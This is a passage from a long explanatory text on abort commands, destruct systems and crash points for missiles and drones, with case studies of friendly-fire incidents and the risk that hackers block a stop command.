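0.1 × 0.03 + (0.9 × 0.03)² = 0.003 + 0.0007 ≈ 0.0037

so the reliability drops to about 0.996, and the system fails nearly four times as often as the standard allows. If the shared causes affected a third channel too, adding it would hardly help, because it would leave the 0.003 untouched. With a tenth of failures still shared, each of the two channels would need a reliability of about 0.991 to bring the pair up to 0.999.

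The Range Commanders Council treats the reliability requirement as met if the system follows the standard's design rules and passes its tests. The rules keep the channels physically apart, and engineers have to look for any single fault that could disable both, even in a design that has two sources of power on paper, as the Snark's did. Samples of each electronic component must survive at least 24 temperature cycles, ranging from −34 °C or colder to 71 °C or hotter, which is three times as many cycles as the units that fly go through. The figure of 0.999 is therefore a prediction from design and component tests, and it holds only if the engineers have found the faults that could disable both channels.

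### Starship's late break-up

Two channels can also share a weakness in the explosive charges they set off. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched both stages of its Starship rocket together for the first time, from Texas. The rocket lost several engines and began to tumble, and the onboard computer sent the destruct command. According to SpaceX, the detonators fired as intended, but the rocket did not break up at once. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds.

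Forty seconds is 160 times the quarter-second delay that most ranges accept. A vehicle flying at 500 metres per second covers 125 metres in a quarter of a second and 20 km in 40 seconds. Starship was high above the Gulf of Mexico, where the delay hurt nobody, but the same delay would have been far more serious on a path towards a city. More receivers or batteries would have made no difference, since the order had already reached the vehicle. SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the next flight, in November 2023.

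### No destruct command on nuclear missiles

Test ranges have used destruct commands for decades. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a safety officer destroyed its two boosters by radio. But Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that American nuclear missiles in service had no equipment for this. He thought this hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The agreement required either country, if it launched a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

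The usual explanation is that Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, feared the Soviet Union might learn the signal and destroy American missiles in flight. Frankel searched air force and contractors' archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea, so it is hard to tell how carefully anyone weighed this fear.

The fear was still reasonable. A false stop on a test range wastes one missile, but in a nuclear war an enemy might cause hundreds of false stops at once, and an enemy that believed it could do this would have less reason to fear retaliation. The failsafe for a lost signal would be even more dangerous on nuclear missiles, since an enemy could trigger it by jamming, without knowing any code. A nuclear missile would need a receiver that does nothing when the signal is lost and acts only on an authenticated command,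 meaning one proven to come from someone entitled to give it.

### Frankel's proposal

Frankel's system had to detect a launch, alert a control centre, let someone decide whether to destroy the missile, send the destruct code and inform the other countries concerned. Infrared satellites already detected the exhaust of ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for that, so a small transmitter would report their launch. Only those with authority to order a launch could declare one unauthorized. Anyone below that level could control either launching missiles or destroying them, but not both.

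The code would travel by satellite, since most missiles would be far from home by the time anyone had decided. Frankel calculated the transmitter power P for a satellite in an orbit of radius R = 42,000 km:

P = 100 × N × 4πR² / (G × A) ≈ 12 watts

Here N is the receiver's noise, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. The signal has to be at least ten times as strong as the noise, and Frankel used a factor of 100 to allow for losses. G, the gain from pointing the satellite's antenna at the Earth, is 158. A, the area over which the missile's antenna collects the signal, is about 8 square centimetres. Twelve watts is less than many light bulbs use, so the expense would be in the satellites and in changing the warheads.

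If a missile is destroyed on its way to another country, that country must believe it is gone, which is not a problem on test ranges. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheapest, but the target country could not see it happen and might launch its own missiles in reply. An ordinary explosion would show up on radar, but the country might suspect a trick. Frankel therefore considered a deliberately weak nuclear explosion far out in space, which satellites could confirm by its X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an ocean or the North Pole and climb to where radar could follow it.

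The destruct code itself would be a random number of 32 bits (ones and zeros), with an identical copy inside the missile. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such numbers. A computer could send them all within seconds, so the missile would accept only a few attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of a correct guess is

100 / 2³² ≈ 1 in 43 million

If the number of attempts is limited, wrong codes can use them up before the right one arrives, and the right code would then fail to stop the missile. The country under threat would have no reason to cause this failure.

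The control centre needs a copy of each new code, and an enemy may be listening. Frankel solved this by combining the code with a second random number, the key, which both ends already hold. The message has a 1 wherever the code and key have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ. In Frankel's six-bit example, the code 011010 and the key 110110 give the message 010011. The centre combines the message with its own copy of the key in the same way and gets 011010 back. Someone who intercepts the message but lacks the key learns nothing about the code, because any code could have produced that message. This holds only if the key is truly random and nobody uses it twice.

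Spies would be a bigger danger than codebreakers. Frankel suggested storing the codes in groups at separate sites and splitting each code so that, for example, any two of three sites could put it together. But McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel therefore added a disable code for wartime, which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver and make a stolen destruct code useless against that missile.

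### One code for the whole force, or one for each missile

Frankel's proposal does not specify how many missiles should share a code. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM*, counts 400 American land-based missiles, each with one warhead. The table assumes 32-bit codes and an enemy who gets 100 guesses that reach every missile in flight.

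| | One code for all 400 | A different code for each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guesses destroy anything | 1 in 43 million | About 1 in 107,000 |
| Missiles lost to a correct guess | Up to 400 | 1 |
| Average loss from guessing | 0.000009 missiles | 0.000009 missiles |
| Missiles at risk if a spy steals one code | 400 | 1 |
| Effect of stopping one stray missile | Destroys any others in flight and reveals the code for all | Destroys only that missile |
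| What the sender must know | That a missile has left | Which missile has left |

Guessing codes would destroy the same number of missiles on average whether they all share one code or each has its own, but a government would care far more about losing 400 missiles at once than about losing one. A single code gives the whole force a shared cause of failure, like a power line common to both channels of a destruct system. It can also be used safely only once, because anyone who recorded the signal can send it again until every missile has a new code.

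Separate codes are better in nearly every way, but they require the control centre to know which missile has been launched. Frankel's power calculation allows for sending 50 different codes, six times each. According to Borja, American land-based missiles are organised in squadrons of 50, so the centre could send the codes for a whole squadron without knowing which missile was flying. It would then have to replace the other 49 codes. Separate codes also lose much of their advantage if someone keeps all 400 in one safe, and a president who needs them within minutes will want them close together.

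### The objections, and how far Frankel's answer holds

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea, mainly because it would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. But they somewhat preferred a system that might reverse a launch to coded launch locks, which could prevent them from firing. American nuclear weapons overseas had had these locks since the 1960s, though the Navy's ships and submarines still did not have them in 1990.

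Other objections concern launching on warning, which means firing missiles before an enemy attack has landed. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made an American command post display incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews were ordered to start their engines before people noticed that the numbers made no sense. Frankel argued that a destruct command would give leaders about 20 more minutes after launching to discover such an error. But leaders who believe they can undo a launch may launch more readily, and the other side would see missiles coming and might not wait to find out whether they would be destroyed. Frankel thought it unrealistic that a president would gamble this way, given the previous 40 years. However, leaders in those years knew they could not undo a launch, so their record is weak evidence of how they would behave if they could.

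Frankel's answer holds against guessing and eavesdropping. The arithmetic is correct, and a longer code requires almost no extra resources. Doubling the code to 64 bits would make a correct guess about four billion times less likely.

The proposal relies on the disable code to protect against stolen destruct codes, but the disable code also makes the missile impossible to stop. Frankel therefore would not send it after a launch on warning, when leaders might still change their minds. A stolen destruct code would work for those 20 minutes or so. A president could have Bundy's assurance of no risk or the ability to stop the missiles, but not both at once, and Frankel does not resolve this conflict. It does not arise for a single missile launched by accident or without authority in peacetime, because no retaliation depends on that missile. For that case, which was Frankel's main concern, the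 proposal looks sound in principle.

The remaining doubt is about the equipment, because a secret code gives no protection if an intruder already controls the computer that checks it, or if the company that supplied the receiver kept a copy of the code. Borja cites American government auditors, who reported in 2018 that testers had taken control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools. The auditors also warned that "any exchange of information is a potential access point for an adversary", and a destruct receiver would add another.

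Ordinary equipment faults can also block a command. On 23 October 2010, a badly seated circuit card in one launch control centre in Wyoming cut five centres off from all 50 of their missiles for almost an hour. The Air Force had investigated a similar fault in 1998 but had not carried out all the recommendations. A destruct command that relied on the same equipment would have been unavailable during the outage.

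Borja writes that American land-based missiles still cannot be recalled after launch. Instead, the United States normally keeps them aimed at the ocean, so that a missile launched by accident would land in the water. Critics call this little more than public relations, because crews can switch to wartime targets almost as easily as changing a television channel. The practice may well help in an accidental launch, but it does not stop someone who chooses a target before launching.

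## From 2003: missed chances to abort, and missiles sent to a safe crash point

Nuclear missiles cannot be recalled, but crews can stop some conventional missiles after launch. One example is the American Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and no one aborted in either case.

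### Two Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

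The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have used a second, unencrypted IFF code common to all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other traffic. The Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, based on types from all over the world, was so broad that a descending jet fitted it.

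The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting is also dangerous if the target really is a missile, because it is heading for the crew's own radar. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed the existing rules.

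After this, commanders wanted a second look before every shot. They had units keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database. Radar interference then made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on Patriot screens. Hawley recounts that the tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found one of the jets.

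The standby setting had worked as a kill switch until the tactical director ordered it lifted, not realizing what would happen. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, saying there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they were shooting at a jet. He doesn't describe the board's evidence, so it is hard to judge the finding about the director. But his point about the crew is convincing, because an abort command is useful only to someone who learns after the launch that it was a mistake. The crew had launched because of a false track, and they needed another source of information to discover that the track was false.

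### How rare mistakes became a fifth of the shots

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had done well at its main job. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period. Two of those flights ended in a Patriot shootdown, which is about one in 20,500. As a share of the system's engagements, the figure looks very different:

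2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. A crew could see thousands of friendly aircraft pass without error, and so learn to trust the system, even though nearly one in five of the targets Patriot engaged was friendly.

Long quiet periods make this worse. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's answer is that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and slow to take over when it goes wrong. He argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever controls the crew has.

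The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The US Air Force, which had authority over Patriot's engagements, went further after the second shootdown and barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software.

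### The drone that hit USS Chancellorsville

A decade later, the US Navy missed two chances to stop a weapon-like target drone. On 16 November 2013, a team at Point Mugu in California, where the runaway Hellcat had taken off in 1956, flew the 13-foot drone straight at the cruiser USS Chancellorsville so the ship's crew could practise tracking it. The drone carried no explosive, and the team was supposed to turn it away before it got too close.

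NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports, based on the Navy's investigation, that the drone did not respond when the team ordered it to turn. The ship's weapon system recommended firing at the drone, but the crew disregarded the recommendation. The drone punched a three-foot hole in the ship and started a fire. Two sailors suffered minor burns, and the repairs took about six months and cost $30 million.

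The team on land knew that the control system had failed or malfunctioned several times that day. They launched anyway and did not tell the ship. According to passages of the investigation printed in the Navy Matters blog post *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a wrong configuration flooded the control network with messages and made it unstable. The radio frequencies were also crowded.

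The crew had a reason to doubt what they saw. In earlier exercises, the display had shown drones still coming towards the ship after they had turned away. A sailor who had seen this repeatedly would probably expect it again. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that people had "false confidence in the system", which made them slower to recognize the problem and act on it.

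The test conductor called "Rogue Drone" at 13:14:17, which was 17 seconds after the impact. The drone's top speed at sea level was 515 knots, or about 265 metres per second. To give the crew even 17 seconds' warning before impact, the conductor would have had to make the call when the drone was still

265 × 17 ≈ 4,500 metres

away, and 34 seconds earlier than he actually did. At that distance, a drone that is about to turn away looks the same as one that isn't. The exercise therefore needed a fixed distance at which the crew would fire at any drone still approaching, whatever the team on land said about it. Such a rule would destroy some drones that were only slow to turn, but a target drone is much cheaper than a $30 million repair.

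### India's BrahMos in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at nearly three times the speed of sound. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile over India at 6:43 pm, and that the missile came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50 pm after flying 124 km through Pakistani airspace. According to Pakistan, the missile carried no live warhead. It damaged property but killed nobody.

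India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch two days later and attributed it to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022, the Indian Air Force said its court of inquiry had instead found that three officers departed from standard procedures. The government dismissed them. In a later court case, the air force said the crew knew that the missiles' combat connectors were still plugged into a junction box, but failed to stop the launcher's commander from carrying out the unsafe act that fired one. The crew therefore had the best chance to stop this missile before launch, and needed only to unplug the connectors or raise an objection.

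Pakistan's foreign ministry publicly asked India whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. India did not answer the question in its public statements. Some commentators have argued that Indian controllers should have destroyed the missile after launch, and others that they had no means of doing so.

The second view seems more likely, though the evidence is indirect. Test missiles carry flight termination equipment, but armed forces tend to leave it out of missiles in service, partly for the reasons American officials gave Frankel. The maker also describes BrahMos as "fire and forget", meaning it needs no help from the launcher after launch. It could still carry a receiver for a destruct command, but it would not need one for anything else.

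Even with a working destruct command, the missile's operators would have faced a difficult choice. They had about seven minutes in total, and perhaps half of that before the missile crossed the border. Destroying it over Indian Punjab would have dropped wreckage on Indian farmland, and destroying it later would have dropped the wreckage on Pakistan. India could also have taken the much simpler step of calling Pakistan on the military hotline, but Pakistan complained that nobody did. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officers had to work out for themselves what was coming towards them.

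### USS Gettysburg's missiles

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of a US carrier group in the Red Sea while the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking the group with missiles and drones. On the night of 21 December, the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles at two of the group's own F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned from a mission. The first missile hit its target just after the two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second narrowly missed. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

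Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot. The sailors in the ship's combat information center, the room from which a crew fights, believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that the approaching jets were cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the problems behind this belief. The ship's IFF was not working properly, and the sailors on duty did not know it. The data network that should have shown the jets' positions had been failing for weeks. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar on the group's surveillance aircraft also had problems.

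The ship had also had little practice with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and that a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The watch was changing at the time of the shooting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the shooting partly to a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. The Navy uses this term for crew members insisting when they think a superior is making a mistake.

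The aircrews were among the first to see what was happening. They watched the launch, thought at first that the missile was meant for a drone, and then saw it turn towards them. They had no way to abort it and could only call the ship, try to outrun the missile or eject. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's lawyer also noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on what others had identified as a missile, and that a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but did not do so for almost five minutes.

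After those five minutes, it was too late to stop either missile. The ship fired the second about a minute after the first, so an order within that minute would have prevented the second launch and protected the second jet. Saving the first jet would have required an abort in flight, and the wording of the order would have mattered. In American air defence doctrine, "cease fire" stops new shots but lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" means that crews must also prevent those missiles from hitting, if they technically can. A person who shouts "cease fire" at such a moment probably wants the missiles in flight stopped too, but the order doesn't require that.

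The investigation found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but also that his team could not help him understand the situation. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

### Did anyone switch off the second missile?

An SM-2 normally homes in on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target, so the ship can cut off the missile's guidance by turning off the beam. Fox News reported in December 2024 that the Navy was investigating whether Gettysburg had switched off the second missile's guidance. Marine Corps Times and The War Zone did not mention a shutdown when they covered the finished investigation a year later.

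The crew of the second jet said the missile's motor burned out as they accelerated away. The missile passed one to two aircraft lengths behind them, or about 100 feet according to The Aviationist, and they saw it explode in the water. A missile that has run out of thrust may fail to catch a fast jet, so the near miss does not show that anyone intervened. A deliberate shutdown could explain why the missile came so close without exploding, but its fuze may also have failed to detect the jet. If someone on Gettysburg did switch off the guidance, it was a rare success for this kind of stop, and the explosion in the water suggests that the warhead was still live.

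### Przewodów: an interceptor that came down on land

The missile that missed the second Super Hornet fell into the sea, but one that came down in Poland on 15 November 2022 killed two men. It hit a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a village about 6 km from the Ukrainian border. Russia was firing around a hundred missiles at Ukraine that day, and some early news reports blamed one of them. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said the missile was probably a Ukrainian interceptor fired at one of the Russian missiles.

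Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky first said the missile was not Ukrainian, then said he could not be completely sure. In September 2023, the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Polish investigators had identified it as a Ukrainian S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence missile. The direction and range of the flight support that finding, because Russian launchers of that type were too far away. NATO's secretary general still held Russia ultimately responsible, since Ukraine was defending itself.

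An S-300 missile is meant to destroy itself in the air if it misses. This one evidently didn't, and it was still carrying its warhead of more than 100 kg when it hit. Nobody in Poland could have done much about it, because even at 500 metres per second it would have crossed the 6 km from the border in 12 seconds.

A country under heavy attack fires so many interceptors that even a reliable self-destruct mechanism will sometimes fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country fires 1,000 interceptors, that 300 miss, and that the mechanism works 99 times in 100:

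1,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 3

Three live missiles then reach the ground beyond the targets they missed. The crews can reduce the danger by firing over empty land, but the attacker decides which direction the targets come from. Holding fire would be worse in most cases, since a cruise missile that gets through is deliberately aimed and usually carries a bigger warhead.

### Waving off an attack

Operators have a better chance of stopping a weapon that flies slowly and sends back pictures. A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until its operator chooses a target. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets an operator watching video from the munition's camera break off the attack if a civilian appears, then attack again or choose another target. The Israeli company UVision describes a similar abort function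 for its Hero munitions, some of which can return and land by parachute.

Wave-off works because the munition can climb away and resume circling, which gives the operator minutes to think. But it can circle only while its battery lasts, and the smallest Switchblade's battery lasts roughly 15 to 20 minutes. A munition that cannot be recovered must then crash or destroy itself, so the operator has to choose a place for that before the battery runs out.

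An operator has little time to call off an attack once the final dive begins. A munition that starts its dive 500 metres from the target at 45 metres per second arrives in 11 seconds. If the picture reaches the operator one second late and the operator needs two seconds to react, the operator cannot save a person who steps into view during the last three seconds. Wave-off also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The makers' descriptions don't include how often wave-off succeeds in combat.

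Larger missiles can have such links too. The US Navy says newer versions of its Tomahawk cruise missile can circle and accept a new target by satellite. Operators could send one to an empty area in the same way.

Making an abort easier to trigger also makes it easier to trigger by mistake. In June 2017, the United States tested an SM-3 interceptor against a ballistic missile target. According to CSIS, an American think tank, a sailor wrongly marked the target as friendly, which started the interceptor's self-destruct sequence. The command worked and the only harm was a failed test, but in a real attack the same mistake would have let a ballistic missile through.

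### A crash point for Storm Shadow

Storm Shadow is a European cruise missile with a range of more than 250 km. Britain, France and Ukraine have used it in combat. Planners load the route and an image of the target before take-off. Near the end of the flight, the missile climbs, drops its nose cover and compares the view from an infrared camera with the stored image. If it cannot find a match and the risk to civilians is high, it flies to a crash point.

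The crash point is a failsafe rather than a kill switch because, according to published descriptions, nobody can redirect a Storm Shadow or order it to destroy itself once the aircraft has released it. The crash point protects people near the target if the missile is lost or cannot recognize its target. It gives no protection if planners have chosen the wrong building, because the missile will recognize that building and hit it. It also doesn't help if a school class walks into the right building after launch. Smoke, snow or damage from an earlier strike could also hide a legitimate target and send the missile to the crash point unnecessarily, which wastes an expensive weapon.

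Brimstone, a smaller British missile for use against vehicles, has a simpler failsafe. It searches for a target only within an area set before launch and destroys itself if it finds none.

### What a safe splashdown requires

A missile needs working steering to reach its crash point, so switching off the guidance should come last in an abort, if at all.

The missile also needs enough fuel to reach the crash point. A diversion of 8 km is only about 3 per cent of a 250 km flight, so keeping fuel in reserve for it reduces the missile's range only slightly. But a missile sent to its maximum range has no reserve, so its crash point must lie along the route or very close to the target.

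It must know its position as well. If jamming has cut off satellite navigation, the missile relies on inertial navigation, whose errors build up. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of

½ × b × t²

With an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the missile is about 50 metres off after 100 seconds, which hardly matters at sea. After ten minutes it is 1.8 km off, enough to put it on a beach instead of in the water. Storm Shadow reduces this error by also comparing the ground below it with a stored map, but that doesn't work over open water.

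Somebody has to keep the area clear of ships or accept some risk. Suppose a shipping lane has one ship per 100 square kilometres, each 200 metres long and 30 metres wide. If the missile comes down at a random point, the chance that it hits a ship is

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.

If the warhead explodes and can kill people 100 metres away, the dangerous area around each ship grows to about 400 by 230 metres, and the chance rises to

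0.01 × 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.00092, or about 1 in 1,100.

Making the warhead safe therefore reduces the risk about fifteenfold in this example. The simplest design is often to delay arming until the missile has passed the last point where it could turn away. A warhead that is already armed needs a fuze that can return to a safe condition.

Finally, someone has to recover the wreck, or at least record where it is. An unexploded warhead on the seabed can end up in a fishing net, and an enemy who finds the missile first can study it. Recovery is easiest in shallow water near a friendly coast, but a missile sent there is also more likely to hit a fishing boat.

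### A time budget of 120 seconds

Consider a cruise missile 30 km from its target, flying at 250 metres per second. A civilian convoy has just stopped at the target, and the missile has a data link and a crash area at sea. It also has only enough fuel for the planned flight, so it must reach the crash area within the time it would have taken to hit the target:

30,000 / 250 = 120 seconds

| Step | Time needed | Time left | Distance flown so far |
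|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the convoy | 20 s | 100 s | 5 km |
| An officer decides to abort | 40 s | 60 s | 15 km |
| The operator sends the command and the missile accepts it | 10 s | 50 s | 17.5 km |
| The missile flies to the crash area | 32 s | 18 s | 25.5 km |

In 32 seconds, the missile flies 8 km, but part of that goes into turning. At three times the acceleration of gravity, its turning circle has a radius of

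r = v² / a = 250² / (3 × 9.81) ≈ 2,120 metres

A right-angle turn takes about 13 seconds, which leaves 19 seconds of straight flight, so the crash area can be up to about 6.8 km to the side of the original path. If the coast is 15 km away, this missile cannot reach the sea, even with the 18 spare seconds.

Those 18 seconds look comfortable, but people don't take the same time on every occasion. Suppose that noticing takes 20 seconds on average with a standard deviation (a typical spread) of 10 seconds, and that deciding takes 40 seconds with a spread of 15. If the two vary independently, their combined spread is

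√(10² + 15²) ≈ 18 seconds

The spare time then equals one standard deviation. If the times follow a bell curve, the abort comes too late about one time in six, even though the plan works on average. The real cases were slower than this example. On Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed without an order, more than twice the total time available in the example. On Chancellorsville, the warning came after the impact.

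A missile flying at BrahMos speed, 900 metres per second, covers the 30 km in 33 seconds, before the officer in the example has finished deciding. To have the same 120 seconds, someone would have to notice the problem when the missile was still 108 km from its target.

With more spare fuel, the missile could turn away later and reach the crash area after the planned time of impact. Choosing the crash area before launch also saves time. But deciding takes a third of the 120 seconds, so the easiest improvement may be to let the officer on watch abort without asking a superior. That would also allow more people to cause a false stop, as the sailor did in 2017.

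## From 2011: shutting down a hacked weapon, and who is able to do it

An abort command works only if the weapon carries it out. Operators in the cases so far faced broken equipment, short warnings and their own mistakes, but not an intruder in the weapon's computer. Engineers call a system compromised when an intruder partly controls its software or inputs. This danger drew wide attention in December 2011, when Iran showed an almost intact American spy drone on television and an Iranian engineer said his country had hijacked it. Americans still dispute that account, but testers working for the US military have since taken control of many American weapon systems.

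### How an intruder blocks a stop command

A stop command passes through several computers before it takes effect. An officer presses a button on a console, the console turns this into a coded message, and a transmitter sends it. On board, a receiver passes the message to a computer, which checks the code and instructs the autopilot. An intruder who controls any of these computers can discard the message. One who controls the computer on board can also send back a false report that the weapon has turned away, so that the officer stops trying.

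Authentication doesn't solve this, because the hacked computer is the one that checks the code. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration with a small quadcopter running ordinary software. The hackers got in through its video camera and replaced the encryption keys that protected its radio link, so the owner's key no longer worked. They then flew it to their own base.

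Extra receivers don't help much either if they all run the same software. Taking a majority vote among three receivers protects well against random faults, because two rarely fail at the same moment. But if an intruder finds a flaw in one receiver, the other two have the same flaw.

### What an independent path needs

A stop command is safe from a hacked guidance computer only if it bypasses that computer. Flight termination systems on test ranges already work largely this way, although their designers worried mainly about faults. The separation must cover every part of the command's path to resist an intruder.

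| Part of the path | Danger if it is shared | Independent version |
|---|---|---|
| Button and transmitter | An intruder in the control station blocks the command before it leaves | A separate console and transmitter |
| Receiver and code check | An intruder on board discards the command | A separate receiver with its own key |
| Power | An intruder switches off the supply | A separate battery |
| Cut-off | The guidance computer turns the motor back on | A valve, switch or fuze barrier that the guidance computer has no wiring to control |
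| Software and maintenance | One flaw, or one infected laptop, reaches both systems | Different software, loaded with different equipment |

The last row is easy to overlook. Two computers that aren't connected in flight may still receive their updates from the same technician's laptop.

Independent shutdown equipment can only cut the thrust, break up the weapon or keep the fuze from firing. It can't send a missile to a crash point, because that requires working guidance, and hacked guidance may fly the missile somewhere else. A reasonable compromise is to order the guidance to fly to the crash point, and to let the independent equipment end the flight if the weapon hasn't turned within a few seconds. At 250 metres per second, the weapon travels a kilometre during a four-second wait.

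The extra receiver also gives intruders another way in. Designers can limit the damage by building a receiver that can stop the weapon but can't steer, arm or fire it. An intruder who breaks into the receiver can then only cause a false stop. Such a receiver can also be very simple, which makes it easier for engineers to check all of it.

### What testers found in American weapons

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, reviewed tests the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapon systems in development. Nearly all the systems had weaknesses serious enough to threaten their missions. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a test official told GAO that such times mean little because a determined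 enemy can spend months trying to break in.

The findings about operators matter more for a kill switch, because people who don't know a weapon is compromised have no reason to stop it. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another restarted the system on purpose, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. One system had an alarm that correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, and its operators had grown used to it. A third team took over the operators' terminals and watched their screens in real time, so a stop button on those terminals would also have been under the testers' control.

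Knowing about an intrusion did not always help operators. In one test, operators noticed the intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around them. In another, the operators needed outside help to get their system working again. GAO also notes that shutting down and restarting, a common fix for an office computer, is problematic for an aircraft.

GAO names no weapons, and each of its examples comes from a single system, so readers can't tell which weapons would have obeyed a stop command. The manufacturers may have fixed some weaknesses before the weapons entered service, but one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

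Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency answered that an enemy has more time and money than testers do. The test conditions support that answer, since most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests GAO reviewed also did not cover counterfeit parts and generally left out the specialised computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines.

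A year later, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still saw "very few instances" in which defenders quickly detected an intrusion and responded effectively. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers 12 systems assessed for their ability to survive enemy action. Six passed, two passed in part and four failed, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. In the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, had passed. The rise to 50 per cent may be real, but 12 systems are too few to be sure. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 would pass by chance about one year in eight.

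Future figures may be less informative. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how deeply and widely DOT&E can oversee weapons testing.

### A helicopter with a hacked camera

If separate hardware is too heavy or expensive, designers can try to isolate programs from each other on one computer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test aircraft was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, before the engineers changed anything, hired testers gained enough control of its systems to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

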